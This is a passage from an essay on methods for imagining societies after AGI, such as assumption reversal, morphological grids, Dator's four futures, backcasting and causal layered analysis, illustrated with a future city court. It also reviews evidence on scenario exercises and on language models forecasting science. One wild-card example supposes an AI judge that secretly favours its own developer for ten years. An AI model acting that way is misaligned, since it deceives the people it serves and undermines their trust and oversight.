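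A second reply is that AI companies could automate their own research long before hospitals or courts change. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent this, because the same company would make the technology and use it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even very capable AI would need real-world experience and people's permission to have large effects. Past forecasts can't settle this disagreement about what advanced AI could do.

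Their essay is mainly about the next few decades, in which they expect people to stay in control and move towards supervising AI. An author can fairly cite it to justify depicting ordinary offices in 2035, but it gives much weaker support for depicting them in a world where AI can reorganise offices itself.

### Sorting the errors

Forecasters seem to make different errors depending on the subject and how far ahead they look, and researchers have studied some combinations of the two much more than others.

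| Subject | Up to about ten years ahead | More than ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Devices and what they can do | Good data, mixed direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected too little of AI, and Epoch AI's forecasters expected too much. | Good data. Many predicted inventions never came (Albright, Mullins). Those that did came early about as often as late. |
| Social life | A few cases, such as Kokotajlo's missing wave of propaganda. | Some data. People predict effects less well than devices (Wise, Karnofsky), but nobody has counted the direction of the errors. |
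| Institutions | Good data on politics. Expert forecasts barely beat a rule of no change, or lost to it (Tetlock). | No count found. |

The last cell matters a great deal for depictions of a post-AGI world, which have to include or leave out states, firms, courts and schools. It is empty partly because people rarely write down a prediction that an institution will survive. Mullins's team found several forecasts about the future of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and treated the disappearance of those countries as a problem of interpretation. Each forecast assumed that the country would still exist, but nobody scored that assumption. A bias toward the familiar is most likely to affect unstated assumptions like this one, which retrospective studies miss because they test what forecasters chose to predict.

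A wholly familiar society may be a poor forecast even if its institutions are stable. Suppose each of ten institutions has a 2% chance of disappearing in any year, independently of the others. Each has about an 82% chance of surviving ten years, so an author guessing about any one of them should keep it. But the chance that all ten survive is only about 13%, so a forecast that keeps them all is probably wrong about at least one, even before allowing for any effect of AGI on the 2%.

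## Methods for imagining futures less tied to the present

A writer can know that at least one familiar institution will probably disappear without knowing which one, or what might replace it. Suppose she has to describe a law court in a city thirty years after AGI. In her first draft, an AI replaces the judge, but for no particular reason she keeps the lawyers for each side, their arguments at a hearing on a fixed day, and the loser's right to appeal.

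Practitioners of foresight, the professional study of possible futures, have developed many procedures for making imagined futures less tied to the present, and they have tried several with courts. The Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies (2005) traces this work to Hawaii's judiciary in the 1970s and counts ten other American state judiciaries that it has since worked with directly. Courts are a difficult setting for it because, as Bezold points out in *On Futures Thinking and the Courts* (1991), lawyers train to apply the past to the present, and speculation can't satisfy the rules of evidence. Sohail Inayatullah, who did futures research for the Hawaii courts, recalls in *Linking the Present and the Future in Judicial Bureaucracies* (1992) an early planning effort in which people were supposed to discuss the purpose of the courts but ended up arguing about parking.

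### Changing what the first draft kept

The easiest method is to list a draft's assumptions and reverse them. A writer who has described a post-AGI court, for example, goes through the description sentence by sentence and notes everything she took for granted, even the obvious. She then writes down the opposite of each assumption and asks what would make it sensible after AGI. Her court waits for somebody to complain, so she imagines software that monitors every contract, notices a late delivery and compensates the buyer before the buyer knows about it. Her court has a lawyer for each side, so she imagines one AI preparing both cases, which could work if both sides trusted it. Reversing the assumption that the court publishes its judgments gives her a reason to keep it, since people need to know the rules they live under. Economists can use Kulveit's questions about economic models in much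 the same way.

One method is to list assumptions about the present and imagine the opposite of each. This takes an afternoon, but a writer can reverse only the assumptions she thinks to write down. A legal historian or an anthropologist would probably list more. The opposites also stay close to the originals, since someone who imagines a court without a judge is still thinking about judges.

Morphological analysis, which the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, is a way to explore combinations of changes. A writer imagining a future court chooses the features that could vary, lists a few options for each and treats every combination as a possible court. *Future of the courts* (Tonn, Stiefel and colleagues, 2012) has two features she can adapt. It builds scenarios from frameworks that are fixed, flexible or improvisational and from jurisdictions that lie within, across or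 outside geographical boundaries.

| Feature | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A human judge | An AI judge | Nobody: each side's AI bargains until they agree |
| Rules | Written in advance | Adjusted as conditions change | Made up for each case |
| Whom the court serves | Residents of the city | Residents of many cities | Members of a group, wherever they live |
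| Length of a case | Months | Seconds | |

The grid contains 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 courts. She next looks for pairs of options that can't go together. A human judge can't decide a case in seconds, so she crosses out the nine courts that combine the two, which leaves 45. Checking pairs saves far more work in a larger grid, since seven features with four options each give 16,384 combinations but only 336 pairs.

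She can then pick a court she would not otherwise have thought of. Suppose the two sides' AIs bargain under rules they make up for the case, the court serves a geographically scattered group, and each case ends in seconds. Two neighbours in one building might then belong to different courts. If one keeps the other awake, she has to work out which court handles the dispute, a question she would not have come across in her first draft.

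Someone who uses a grid to imagine future courts can bring back familiar assumptions when she crosses out combinations. She might reject bargaining AIs combined with rules written in advance because she thinks written rules need a judge to apply them, even though people already settle most lawsuits by bargaining over what a judge would probably decide. The grid also can't vary anything she left out of it, so in all 54 courts somebody has a dispute and wants it settled.

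Both methods go straight from today's court to the court after AGI, although much may change in between. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) lists possible changes of this kind in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, published for AI Impacts. He writes that people usually imagine advanced AGI appearing in a world basically like the present. He gathered entries by brainstorming, asking others and reading existing lists, such as Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, then kept those that seemed plausible and likely to matter for AI safety or policy. Readers give each entry a probability, and a button he made with Asya Bergal generates a random future from these probabilities.

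The writer might draw software that reliably changes people's opinions and a movement for the legal rights of AI systems. Then, before AGI arrived, the city may have abolished juries because either side could use the software to persuade jurors, and an AI system may already have filed a lawsuit.

Kokotajlo thinks a random draw is less biased than the usual way of building a detailed scenario, in which an author chooses an important feature and then adds details that fit it, filling in the past to justify the present. He also doubts that people can choose at random in their heads. Once, the generated futures looked so crazy that he decided his probabilities were too high. He may have been right, but someone biased toward the familiar would react the same way to a realistic future.

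The button ignores connections between entries, so it can produce combinations that make no sense. One remedy is to generate only the next five years, revise all the probabilities based on what happened, and repeat. When a reader asked why the world should look so different before AGI, Kokotajlo conceded that he might have been overconfident about how many people expected this.

A more recent attempt, Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), focuses on the order of changes and sketches three paths. On the first, AI has modest effects until a sudden intelligence explosion, so the court would enter the AGI era much as it is now. On the second, AI speeds up the economy first, so judges would have spent years on disputes involving AI agents by the time AGI arrives. On the third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, so both sides in a lawsuit might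 already rely on the same system for the facts. Forethought worries that the first path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture. In a LessWrong post of the same name, a co-author accepts that predictions about early changes will be partly wrong, but thinks assuming "present reality + AGI" is a lot worse.

### More than one story

A writer can use all these methods and still settle on one favourite story. Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, designed an exercise to prevent this. He had collected images of the future from company plans, politicians' statements, science fiction and his own students, and concluded that nearly all fit one of four types. *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009) calls these continued growth, collapse, discipline (society is organised around some value other than growth) and transformation (technology turns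 life, including human life, into something new).

Dator's exercise needs at least 12 people, divided into groups of three to ten. Each group receives a description of one future, without seeing the others, and has to accept it as people accept the time and place of their birth. The members discuss what most people do in that world, which of today's problems have gone and which new ones have appeared. They then judge how likely and how desirable that future is, and name five things to do now to bring about the parts they like and five to prevent the rest. Dator places the exercise between a discussion of the community's past and present and one about the future its members want.

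The growth group might describe a court that handles millions of cheap lawsuits and gives faster service to those who pay. The collapse group might describe a city where the AI judge has stopped because its chips have worn out and nobody can replace them, and where no living person has ever run a trial. The discipline group might imagine a city that values harmony above winning and refuses to hear a case until the two sides have eaten together ten times. The transformation group could start from one of Dator's own examples, in which the old political systems no longer matter but some old-fashioned groups of humans keep them going in memory of the past. The court could then be something like a historical re-enactment, where the judges wear real robes but have no power.

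AGI fits Dator's scheme a little awkwardly, because he lists AI among the causes of transformation. To use the other three types, the writer has to ask how AGI itself could lead to growth without transformation, to collapse or to discipline, which is a useful question. Dator's claim that all four are equally probable in the long run is harder to accept, because he gives no evidence for it and "collapse" covers anything from a local depression to human extinction. The claim is better understood as a way to make people take each future seriously.

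The groups can also fall back on stock images such as ruins or flying cars. FoAM's *Four Generic Futures* warns that the four futures can become "unimaginative cliches" without careful guidance and recommends the technique for groups that know the past and present well.

*Future Ready Court Exercises*, from the US National Center for State Courts, offers court staff a milder exercise. Staff rate 13 drivers of change, such as income inequality and trust in institutions, over the next five to ten years. They then adapt four ready-made scenarios, which differ in whether social discord eases or worsens and whether data-driven public services improve or decline. These scenarios would help a court plan its next budget. But staff consider how each one would affect courts, their own roles and the people who use courts, so the exercise assumes that courts, their staff and their users will still exist.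 The guide also suggests asking a chatbot to summarize each driver, which is quick but may produce the most conventional account.

Dator would think this too tame, since his second "law of the future", in *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not*, is that "any useful idea about the futures should appear to be ridiculous". New technologies allow new behaviour, which seems obscene or stupid at first and eventually normal. An idea that sounds sensible now probably includes too little of this new behaviour. For a similar reason, The Voroscope's *On examining Preposterous! futures* (2015) gives futures that we judge impossible their own category, and calls it perhaps the most important.

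Not every ridiculous idea is useful, and Dator admits that some deserve ridicule. He gives futurists the job of finding evidence that makes a ridiculous idea plausible. For example, trying a defendant 10,000 times in one morning is absurd if the defendant is a person. But if the defendant is an AI system accused of fraud, the court could use the fact that software can be copied, put each copy in the same situation and count how many cheat. Without such evidence, ridicule mostly reflects what the audience is used to. Inuit communities in Greenland settled quarrels with song duels, in which opponents sang insults at each other, but a court that worked this way would sound like a joke to people who didn't know the practice.

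To test a finished scenario, an author can add a wild card, a single event that seems unlikely but would have large effects, and work out how people would respond. In the writer's city, an audit might reveal that the AI judge has slightly favoured its own developer for ten years. The writer would then have to decide whether the city reopens four million verdicts and who would judge them. From about 1980, researchers in Hawaii's courts presented lawyers and administrators with issues of this kind, including the rights of robots and the secession of Hawaii. According to *Learnings from Futures Studies* (2013), they also discussed the possible collapse of the state's judiciary.

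Adding wild cards, or surprise events, to a scenario takes an hour and requires a good list of events, but the list often comes from last year's news or from films. Wild cards also tend to leave the rest of the scenario unchanged. After a scandal involving an AI judge, for example, the writer may simply have the city install a better one.

All of these futures can still reflect the author's own preferences. Someone who dislikes regulation will probably imagine a good future with little of it and a bad one with too much. Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Eutopia is Scary* that a truly good future would shock us, just as our world would amaze, disgust and frighten Benjamin Franklin even if he agreed that life had improved. To test this, Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. He started with an absurd idea and added every arguably good idea that offended him,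 without deliberately making the world worse. He loves science as public knowledge, so in this world discussing science in public is rude, like revealing the end of a film.

He turned this into an exercise in *Building Weirdtopia*, in which the writer describes a utopia, a dystopia and a "weirdtopia", which is strange but arguably better than the utopia. For the writer's court, the utopia might be a free and impartial verdict within a day. In the dystopia, a company owns the judge and keeps the verdicts secret. In a weirdtopia, everyone knows that an AI could settle the case in a second, but nobody asks it to. Each side must argue the other's case in public until the opponent agrees that it has done so fairly. This takes months, lawyers are not allowed to help, and some people with good claims never get any money. The citizens put up with it because they found that neighbours who had done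 it could live next to each other again.

A reader who values the right to a lawyer should dislike this court, and might still wonder whether it is better. But the reader's offence is not evidence that it is. Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non sequiturs, and points out that the great majority of possible changes make things worse. One safeguard is to ask what problem each strange feature solves, or which premise produces it, and to remove any feature for which there is no answer. By this test the writer would keep the argument swap, which has a purpose, and cut a detail like everyone in court wearing blue, which would only be decoration.

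The exercise may also work less well with repetition. Yudkowsky was drawn to the world that was meant to repel him, and afterwards couldn't invent another that shocked him as much. A weirdtopia depends on its author, since it consists of whatever that person finds offensive, so several people with different politics would produce a wider range of them. A less demanding approach, from Cold Takes' *Visualizing Utopia*, is to write a series of utopias, ranging from the status quo with a few specific changes to a radical one that sounds more perfect and more frightening.

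### Working backwards, outwards and from the past

Forecasters usually start from the present and extend its trends. In backcasting, the author starts with a desirable future and works back to today, asking at each point what must already be in place. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982 in work on energy policy.

Suppose the writer wants residents to be able to overturn the AI judge's verdicts thirty years after AGI. That requires people who understand the verdicts well enough to reject them, so law schools must still be training human judges in year 20, even though AI handles almost every case. Nobody becomes a good judge without hearing cases, so by year 10 the city must reserve some for humans and accept slower and sometimes worse rulings. That law must pass while human voters can still insist on it, perhaps before AGI arrives. Working backward in this way shows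 the writer that a familiar right of appeal could easily vanish unless people take unfamiliar steps to keep it.

Backcasting can show that a future is reachable, but it is little help in judging whether that future is likely, since every step on the route has to succeed. It also deliberately fills in the past to justify a chosen end, which Kokotajlo warns against. People choose that end today, so it may reflect only today's wishes. A serious version needs specialists in each step and can take months.

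The futures wheel, which the American futurist Jerome Glenn invented in 1971, helps writers work out the indirect effects of a change. The writer puts the change in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in a second ring. Asimov's Writer Z reasoned in a similar way when he got from the car to the suburbs.

A writer imagining a future city might put "a verdict costs one cent" at the center of a futures wheel. One direct consequence is that people sue over tiny things, such as a borrowed umbrella. In the second ring, friends agree on terms before lending anything, and in the third, refusing to write terms becomes a declaration of love. Another direct consequence is that few people become lawyers. Since many politicians began as lawyers, the city's parliament would in time draw its members from some other profession, and they might write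 very different laws.

A group can fill in a futures wheel in an hour. If each point leads to five consequences, the third ring holds 125, and most will be wrong because each depends on three uncertain links. The method also changes only one thing at a time. In the umbrella example, the friends live in a world otherwise like ours, although AGI would also have changed their work, their homes and possibly their need for umbrellas.

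Studying history gives a better sense of how much can change at once. Inayatullah suggests that courts use a sixty-year horizon, looking at the last thirty years and the next thirty to see how their purpose changes. The forecaster Paul Saffo recommends looking back twice as far as one looks forward.

For the court after AGI, even that may be too short. If technology moved ten times faster than now, thirty years would bring 300 years of technological change at today's pace, so the writer should look at a court of about 1726. In London at that time, a person on trial for theft usually had no lawyer, and the victim usually brought the prosecution. England had no general right of criminal appeal until 1907. But judges and juries were already centuries old. Two features of her first draft, the lawyer on each side and the appeal, are much newer than the hearing before a judge and so may be less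 likely to last, although age is only a rough guide.

Studying the past can also make people too comfortable. Inayatullah describes legal history as a pendulum that swings between formal trials and informal mediation, and he asks whether the law should wait for periods of rapid change to pass. Humans did all the judging in every swing so far, so the pattern may not hold if AI systems judge cases. An author who studies only London will learn what has lasted in England, which may differ from what has lasted elsewhere.

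### Whose court is it?

Inayatullah later developed causal layered analysis to question the cultural assumptions behind an imagined future. It divides an issue into four layers, from top to bottom: the "litany" of complaints heard in the news, the systems that cause the problem, the worldview that makes those systems seem natural, and a myth or metaphor. Participants work down through the layers, replace the metaphor at the bottom, and work back up to see what else changes.

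| Layer | The writer's first court | A court built on another metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | Cases take too long | Too many neighbours stop speaking |
| Systems | Too few judges, so the city adds an AI | AI establishes the facts, and people have time to meet |
| Worldview | Justice treats separate individuals by the same rules | Justice repairs relationships |
| Metaphor | A contest | Mending a net |

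An AI that decides in a second does very well by the first column but may be useless by the second, because the neighbours still aren't speaking. The writer had assumed that speed was the aim, and the earlier methods might not have made her notice this.

The analysis takes about a day and needs a skilled facilitator, who can easily influence the result. The method provides no way to tell whether "mending a net" is the right metaphor or just a pleasant one. Participants may also be tempted to borrow another people's idea of justice without its obligations. For example, a community that repairs relationships may also press a victim to forgive.

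Inayatullah's idea of the "used future" is a quicker check. A used future is an image borrowed from somewhere else, often without noticing and sometimes after the people who had it first have started to regret it. His usual example is Asian cities that copied Western patterns of development. The writer can ask where her AI judge came from. If the idea came from a country where people complain mainly about court delays, it may be a poor choice for a city where they complain mainly that judges take bribes, or where they take most quarrels to an elder. But borrowing isn't always a mistake. Many countries adopted trial by jury or written constitutions from abroad and valued them.

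UNESCO runs futures literacy laboratories, which Riel Miller developed there. In these workshops, which typically last a few days, people learn to notice the assumptions they use when they think about the future. In a workshop about courts, for example, participants first describe the court they expect and the court they want. The facilitators then ask them to imagine a world designed to fit neither description, perhaps a city where nobody owns anything for longer than a day, so that most lawsuits about property have no point. Finally, the participants return to their first descriptions and write down the questions they had not thought to ask.

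The laboratory can succeed even if nobody believes the strange world will come about, because that world isn't meant as a forecast. This also makes it hard to tell whether a laboratory has succeeded. Inayatullah conceded in 1992 that there was no way to measure an increase in "future awareness". He also noticed that the shock of such meetings fades and people go back to imagining a future that continues the present.

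Experiential futures let people see and touch an imagined world, which is meant to make the shock stronger. Stuart Candy's *The Futures of Everyday Life* covers methods from immersive performances to single "artifacts from the future". Candy and Jake Dunagan led the best-known example, for a project on Hawaii in 2050. In August 2006, more than 500 residents arrived at a convention centre where a large team had spent days turning four rooms into Dator's four futures, with props, sounds and actors. Without any preparation, each group spent 45 minutes in each of two futures.

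An object costs much less to make than a room. The writer could post people a mock letter from the court saying that they have lost a case they never heard about, that the money has left their account and that they had nine seconds to appeal. Someone holding the letter will probably ask questions that a reader of her scenario would miss, such as how anyone could appeal in nine seconds and whose AI was supposed to be watching. People with no interest in reading scenarios can also respond to the letter or make one of their own.

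The same vividness can make a future seem more likely than it is. Students in Carroll's study thought an election result more likely after imagining it, and spending 45 minutes in a furnished room might well have a stronger effect. Designers also have to build the future from things they can buy, so it includes familiar objects such as chairs, signs and, in this case, an envelope.

### Experts and precise guesses

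AGI researchers have begun to hold meetings about the society that might follow AGI, though these are more like academic conferences than Dator's rooms. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", convened the Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria workshop with colleagues on July 14, 2025. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises the talks, several of which used looser forms of the methods described above. Morgan MacInnes examined past cases in which competition over technology pushed states to protect their citizens less. Liam Patell replied with a game-theoretic model in which citizens can keep their welfare under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. Beatrice Erkers presented two alternative futures, one in which people coordinate to keep AI as a tool and one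 in which technology develops in a decentralised way.

Duvenaud thought the historical comparisons were useful because they made an abstract subject concrete. He also wished he had asked speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, "even implausible ones". He thought that "speculation by experts is undersupplied", perhaps because it looks amateurish. Inayatullah saw a similar reluctance in Hawaii, where managers wanted one plan instead of a range of futures. The organisers of a 1990 national conference on the courts tried to overcome such reluctance by assuring participants beforehand that good futures research meant being free to say outrageous things. The participants then imagined global courts and green courts, among others.

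The institute announced a second workshop, on culture, economics and governance after AGI, for December 3, 2025, alongside the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in San Diego. Duvenaud's wish would be easy to try there. Each speaker could write down one specific claim about the court, such as "thirty years after AGI, a human will hear fewer than one in a thousand of the city's disputes", and assign it a probability. A legal historian, an economist and an AI researcher would probably give very different numbers, and they could then look for the assumptions behind the differences.

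## Evidence on whether these methods work

A workshop like Duvenaud's could give people stranger ideas about future courts, more accurate probabilities, or better plans. A method can help with one of these and harm another, though people who recommend foresight methods often treat them as one benefit. Suppose a city's officials spend a day imagining ten unfamiliar courts and go home with more ideas. They may also overestimate how likely each court is, and then spend the budget preparing for the most vivid one.

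Researchers have run good experiments on originality, fewer on probabilities and hardly any on decisions.

### More original ideas

Ward's group, which ran the imaginary-animal experiments, also looked for instructions that would make the animals less familiar. In three experiments published in 2004, people imagined life on other planets. The instructions encouraged some people to think of specific Earth animals and others to think about the planet's conditions and what a creature would need to survive there. People given the more abstract instructions invented more original creatures.

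A scenario writer could try the same thing. She could start from the fact that some people break their promises and everyone else wants to know whom to trust, rather than from "a court after AGI", which will make her think of a court. A court is one answer, but so is a public record of who keeps their word, or a deposit that people lose if they don't. The 2004 experiments make this worth trying, but they don't show that it works for societies. A society's needs are also harder to list than an animal's, and a writer may include "a steady income" without noticing that it belongs to her own time.

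Pacific Standard's *How to Inspire Creative Thinking* reports a seemingly contrary result from two small experiments. People who had practised recalling a memory in detail then thought of more kinds of uses for ordinary objects. The exercise made no difference to their scores on other creativity tests. The two findings may be compatible, since thinking of many uses for an object is a different task from inventing something unlike anything you know.

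What people see before they start matters at least as much. *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) reports the study in which some students saw three example creatures, all with four legs, antennae and a tail, before drawing their own. In the first experiment, with 94 students, each of these features appeared on average in 24% of the drawings by students who had seen the examples and 11% of those by students who had not. Students in both groups drew about three creatures each, so the examples made the ideas more alike without increasing their number. In a second experiment, with 91 students, a 23-minute task between seeing the examples and drawing did not significantly weaken the effect.

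The third experiment tested whether people can resist the examples if somebody warns them. It divided 80 students into four equal groups.

| What the students saw and heard | Average share of drawings with each feature |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples only | 25% |
| Examples, and a request to be as different from them as possible | 33% |
| Examples, and a request for similar ideas | 44% |

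Even warning students explicitly that such examples restrict people's creativity didn't help. The warning may not have made things worse either, since the difference between 25% and 33% could be chance. The students who were asked for similar ideas copied much more, which suggests the others hadn't been copying on purpose.

Smith and colleagues also describe earlier work in which engineering students and professional designers copied features of an example even when the features were unsuitable. An example's omissions can carry over too. In a task to design a measuring cup for blind people, participants who had seen an example without an overflow device tended to leave one out of their own designs.

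This is a problem for foresight exercises that begin with ready-made scenarios, like the four the National Center for State Courts gives court staff. If none of them mentions who pays for the courts, the staff may not think about it. A facilitator could ask people to write down their own ideas before showing them the examples. But people who see no examples will supply their own, as Ward's students did with dogs and cats, so this removes only one source of copying.

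### Better probabilities

Consultants who sell scenario exercises often say the exercises cure overconfidence, because people who have imagined several futures become less sure of the one they expected. Tetlock tested this by having his political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about Japan's economy. He described the results near the end of *Expert Political Judgment*.

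According to a 2006 Econlib summary, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts had explored increasingly specific paths, such as Quebec leaving and Alberta then moving closer to the United States, and each path came to seem more likely, as support theory predicts.

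The exercise affected some experts more than others. Tetlock calls experts who rely on one big theory hedgehogs and those who draw on many ideas foxes. Foxes usually forecast better, but here the foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. They knew enough to make each path convincing and were willing to take even the strange paths seriously, which hedgehogs dismissed.

Scaling the experts' numbers back to 100% would make them consistent, but it wouldn't repair the damage. Suppose an expert first gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up, and after the exercise gives 78% and 80%. If she divides both by 1.58, they add up to 100% again, but her estimate of the chance of a break-up has still more than doubled, to 51%, because of some stories.

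The experts also raised their probabilities for events that never happened. This is weaker evidence of error, because an event can be fairly likely and still not happen. Quebec, for example, voted against independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point.

Other experiments have had results more favourable to scenarios. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, widening them should make them more accurate. Schoemaker suggested that a detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely than it should, which offsets people's tendency to rule such outcomes out. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek measured the width of people's ranges separately from their stated confidence, and found that scenarios could widen the ranges while making people feel more confident.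 In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found that using several scenarios did not reliably raise or lower experts' confidence in their judgements about long-term investments.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Someone might be 90% sure that unemployment in 2035 will be between 4% and 8%, then widen that range to between 3% and 25% after considering scenarios about AI. This looks like a cure for overconfidence. If a researcher had instead asked him for the probability of each of five unemployment levels, the same scenarios might have led him to raise all five, which looks like a mistake. In both cases he has started to take more outcomes seriously.

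Whether imagining an unfamiliar future corrects a person's bias depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who is certain that wages will survive AGI would probably benefit from imagining an economy without them, but someone who already gives their disappearance a 30% chance might raise that estimate too far. A scenario exercise doesn't reveal participants' starting beliefs, so a facilitator should at least ask for their probabilities beforehand.

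The best evidence that people can learn to give better probabilities comes from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* reports that one team, the Good Judgment Project, studied over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 possible events. The organisers scored forecasts with the Brier rule, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. If you give an event 80% and it happens, your score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it doesn't happen, your score is 1.28. Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50% scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens.

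The project trained some of its volunteers for less than an hour a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. *Better forecasting* calls this training a rare exception, because there is limited evidence that directly training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the project's debiasing module improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The scenario training taught people to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, a check that Tetlock's earlier experts could have used. It also taught them to examine their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases.

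But the forecasters answered questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012, which they were asked in September 2011. They had a short list of candidates and soon learned the answer. An author who describes a society thirty years after AGI has neither advantage.

Testing longer forecasts is possible but slow. *Long range subjective probability* revisits questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 about whether national borders and countries' nuclear status would change. Researchers could not score all the answers until 2022. The questions were also fairly simple and concerned slow changes with known causes.

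### What the 2026 review finds missing

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), mainly covers methods of forecasting when AGI might arrive. That ought to be easier to forecast than what society would be like afterwards, but the review found that nobody can yet measure forecasters' accuracy on the central question. Small teams built the most influential models, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce their results or find errors in the code.

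Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap may reflect the time needed to deploy the machines. But if experts' answers depend this much on the question, two workshop groups with the same views could give dates decades apart.

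People can test their forecasts on questions about the near future, and Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI developments six to 24 months ahead. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Scores on a mathematics test rose so fast that the result was at the far edge of what forecasters had thought possible. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Feedback may therefore help some people correct their expectation of slow change, though skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting changes in courts or wages.

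Discussion doesn't necessarily lead experts to agree either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent months in structured debate and still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI. The workshop speakers who compare their probabilities for human judges might also still disagree. They could learn which assumptions divide them, but that is different from agreeing on a more accurate estimate.

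The review covers scenarios only briefly, despite its title. It describes scenarios, simulation and science fiction as useful additions to quantitative forecasting. It credits science fiction with "demonstrated predictive value" for sudden change, citing cyberspace, social media and the attention economy as examples. These successes were chosen in hindsight, which is also the weakness of Clarke's collection of failed predictions. The review is not systematic, and none of its eight recommendations is to test whether scenario exercises improve judgement.

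### Decisions and lasting effects

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to organise scenarios, and to plan for futures that are plausible, serious and hard to handle. Military planners do this for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The advice is sensible, since a plan can be worth having even if the event is unlikely. However, the review supports it with analogy and experience, and does not compare organisations that planned this way with those that did not.

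The few relevant experiments measure decisions only over a short time. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In the field experiments by Phadnis and colleagues, experts judged an investment more favorably after using a scenario in which it was useful, and less favorably after one in which it wasn't. After using several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

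A preference for flexibility is probably an improvement when the future is very uncertain, but it means paying for things that may never be needed, such as a few human judges a city keeps in case its AI judge fails. To find out whether the experts made better decisions, researchers would have to wait and compare the results, ideally across many investments, because a good decision can turn out badly by chance.

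Nobody has measured how long the effects last, or measured the fading surprise that Inayatullah noticed in Hawaii. A study could assign some city departments at random to a scenario exercise and give others the same time for ordinary planning. A year later, researchers could count how many plans had changed and ask both groups to describe their city in 2060. If the first group's cities were no less familiar than the second group's, the exercise probably had little lasting effect.

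Officials might also use forecasts more if the forecasts showed how their choices would change the outcome, which is why Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions. For example, a city could use a forecast that residents have a 10% chance of being able to overturn an AI judge's verdicts in thirty years if it stops training human judges, and a 40% chance if it continues. A single estimate of 20% wouldn't help the city choose. But the conditional estimates would still be guesses, and nobody could check both, since the city can follow only one policy.

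### Can language models forecast change?

AI systems might notice what human authors miss, because they are trained on far more history and science than any person has read. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six language models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The main results cover advances that became public after the models' training data ended. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, choose from four options the method that would achieve it, propose a method of their own, and estimate when the advance would appear.

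| Model | Will it happen? (chance = 50%) | Which method? (chance = 25%) | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 25.6 months late |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4.9 months late |

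The models were good at recognising a promising method but no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Every model's predicted dates were also too late on average. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted that a finding about safer opioid painkillers in mice would appear in November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025. Letting models search the web for information from before their cutoff dates improved the forecasts, but the problems remained.

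When a model predicts dates that are too late, it could be showing the same bias toward the familiar that people show. A writer who uses those dates to time the steps in a scenario may end up with a future that changes too slowly.

But the way the researchers chose the advances probably explains some of the delay. They asked the models to date only advances that had become public by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so the advances it had to forecast all appeared within about seven months. Its guesses could be a few months too early at most, but many years too late. The test would also leave out any advance it correctly expected in 2029. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would therefore seem to predict advances too late. To measure the delay fairly, researchers would need a list of possible advances drawn up beforehand, including those that never happened.

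The yes-or-no test avoids part of this problem because it includes altered claims that did not come true. But the alterations can be small, and a human scientist might also struggle to predict which version of a finding about mice will prove correct. The test also covers individual scientific results, not changes in society. Newer models may do better on it.

The models' own proposals are more worrying for scenario writers. Wu and colleagues scored these proposals from 0 to 10. Between GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4, the score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2 and the score for novelty from 2.4 to 4.9, but the score for how closely a proposal matched the method scientists eventually used rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Newer models can help an author who wants more unusual ideas, but the detail in their proposals grew much faster than the accuracy, and people tend to find detailed stories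 more believable.

### Language models as co-authors
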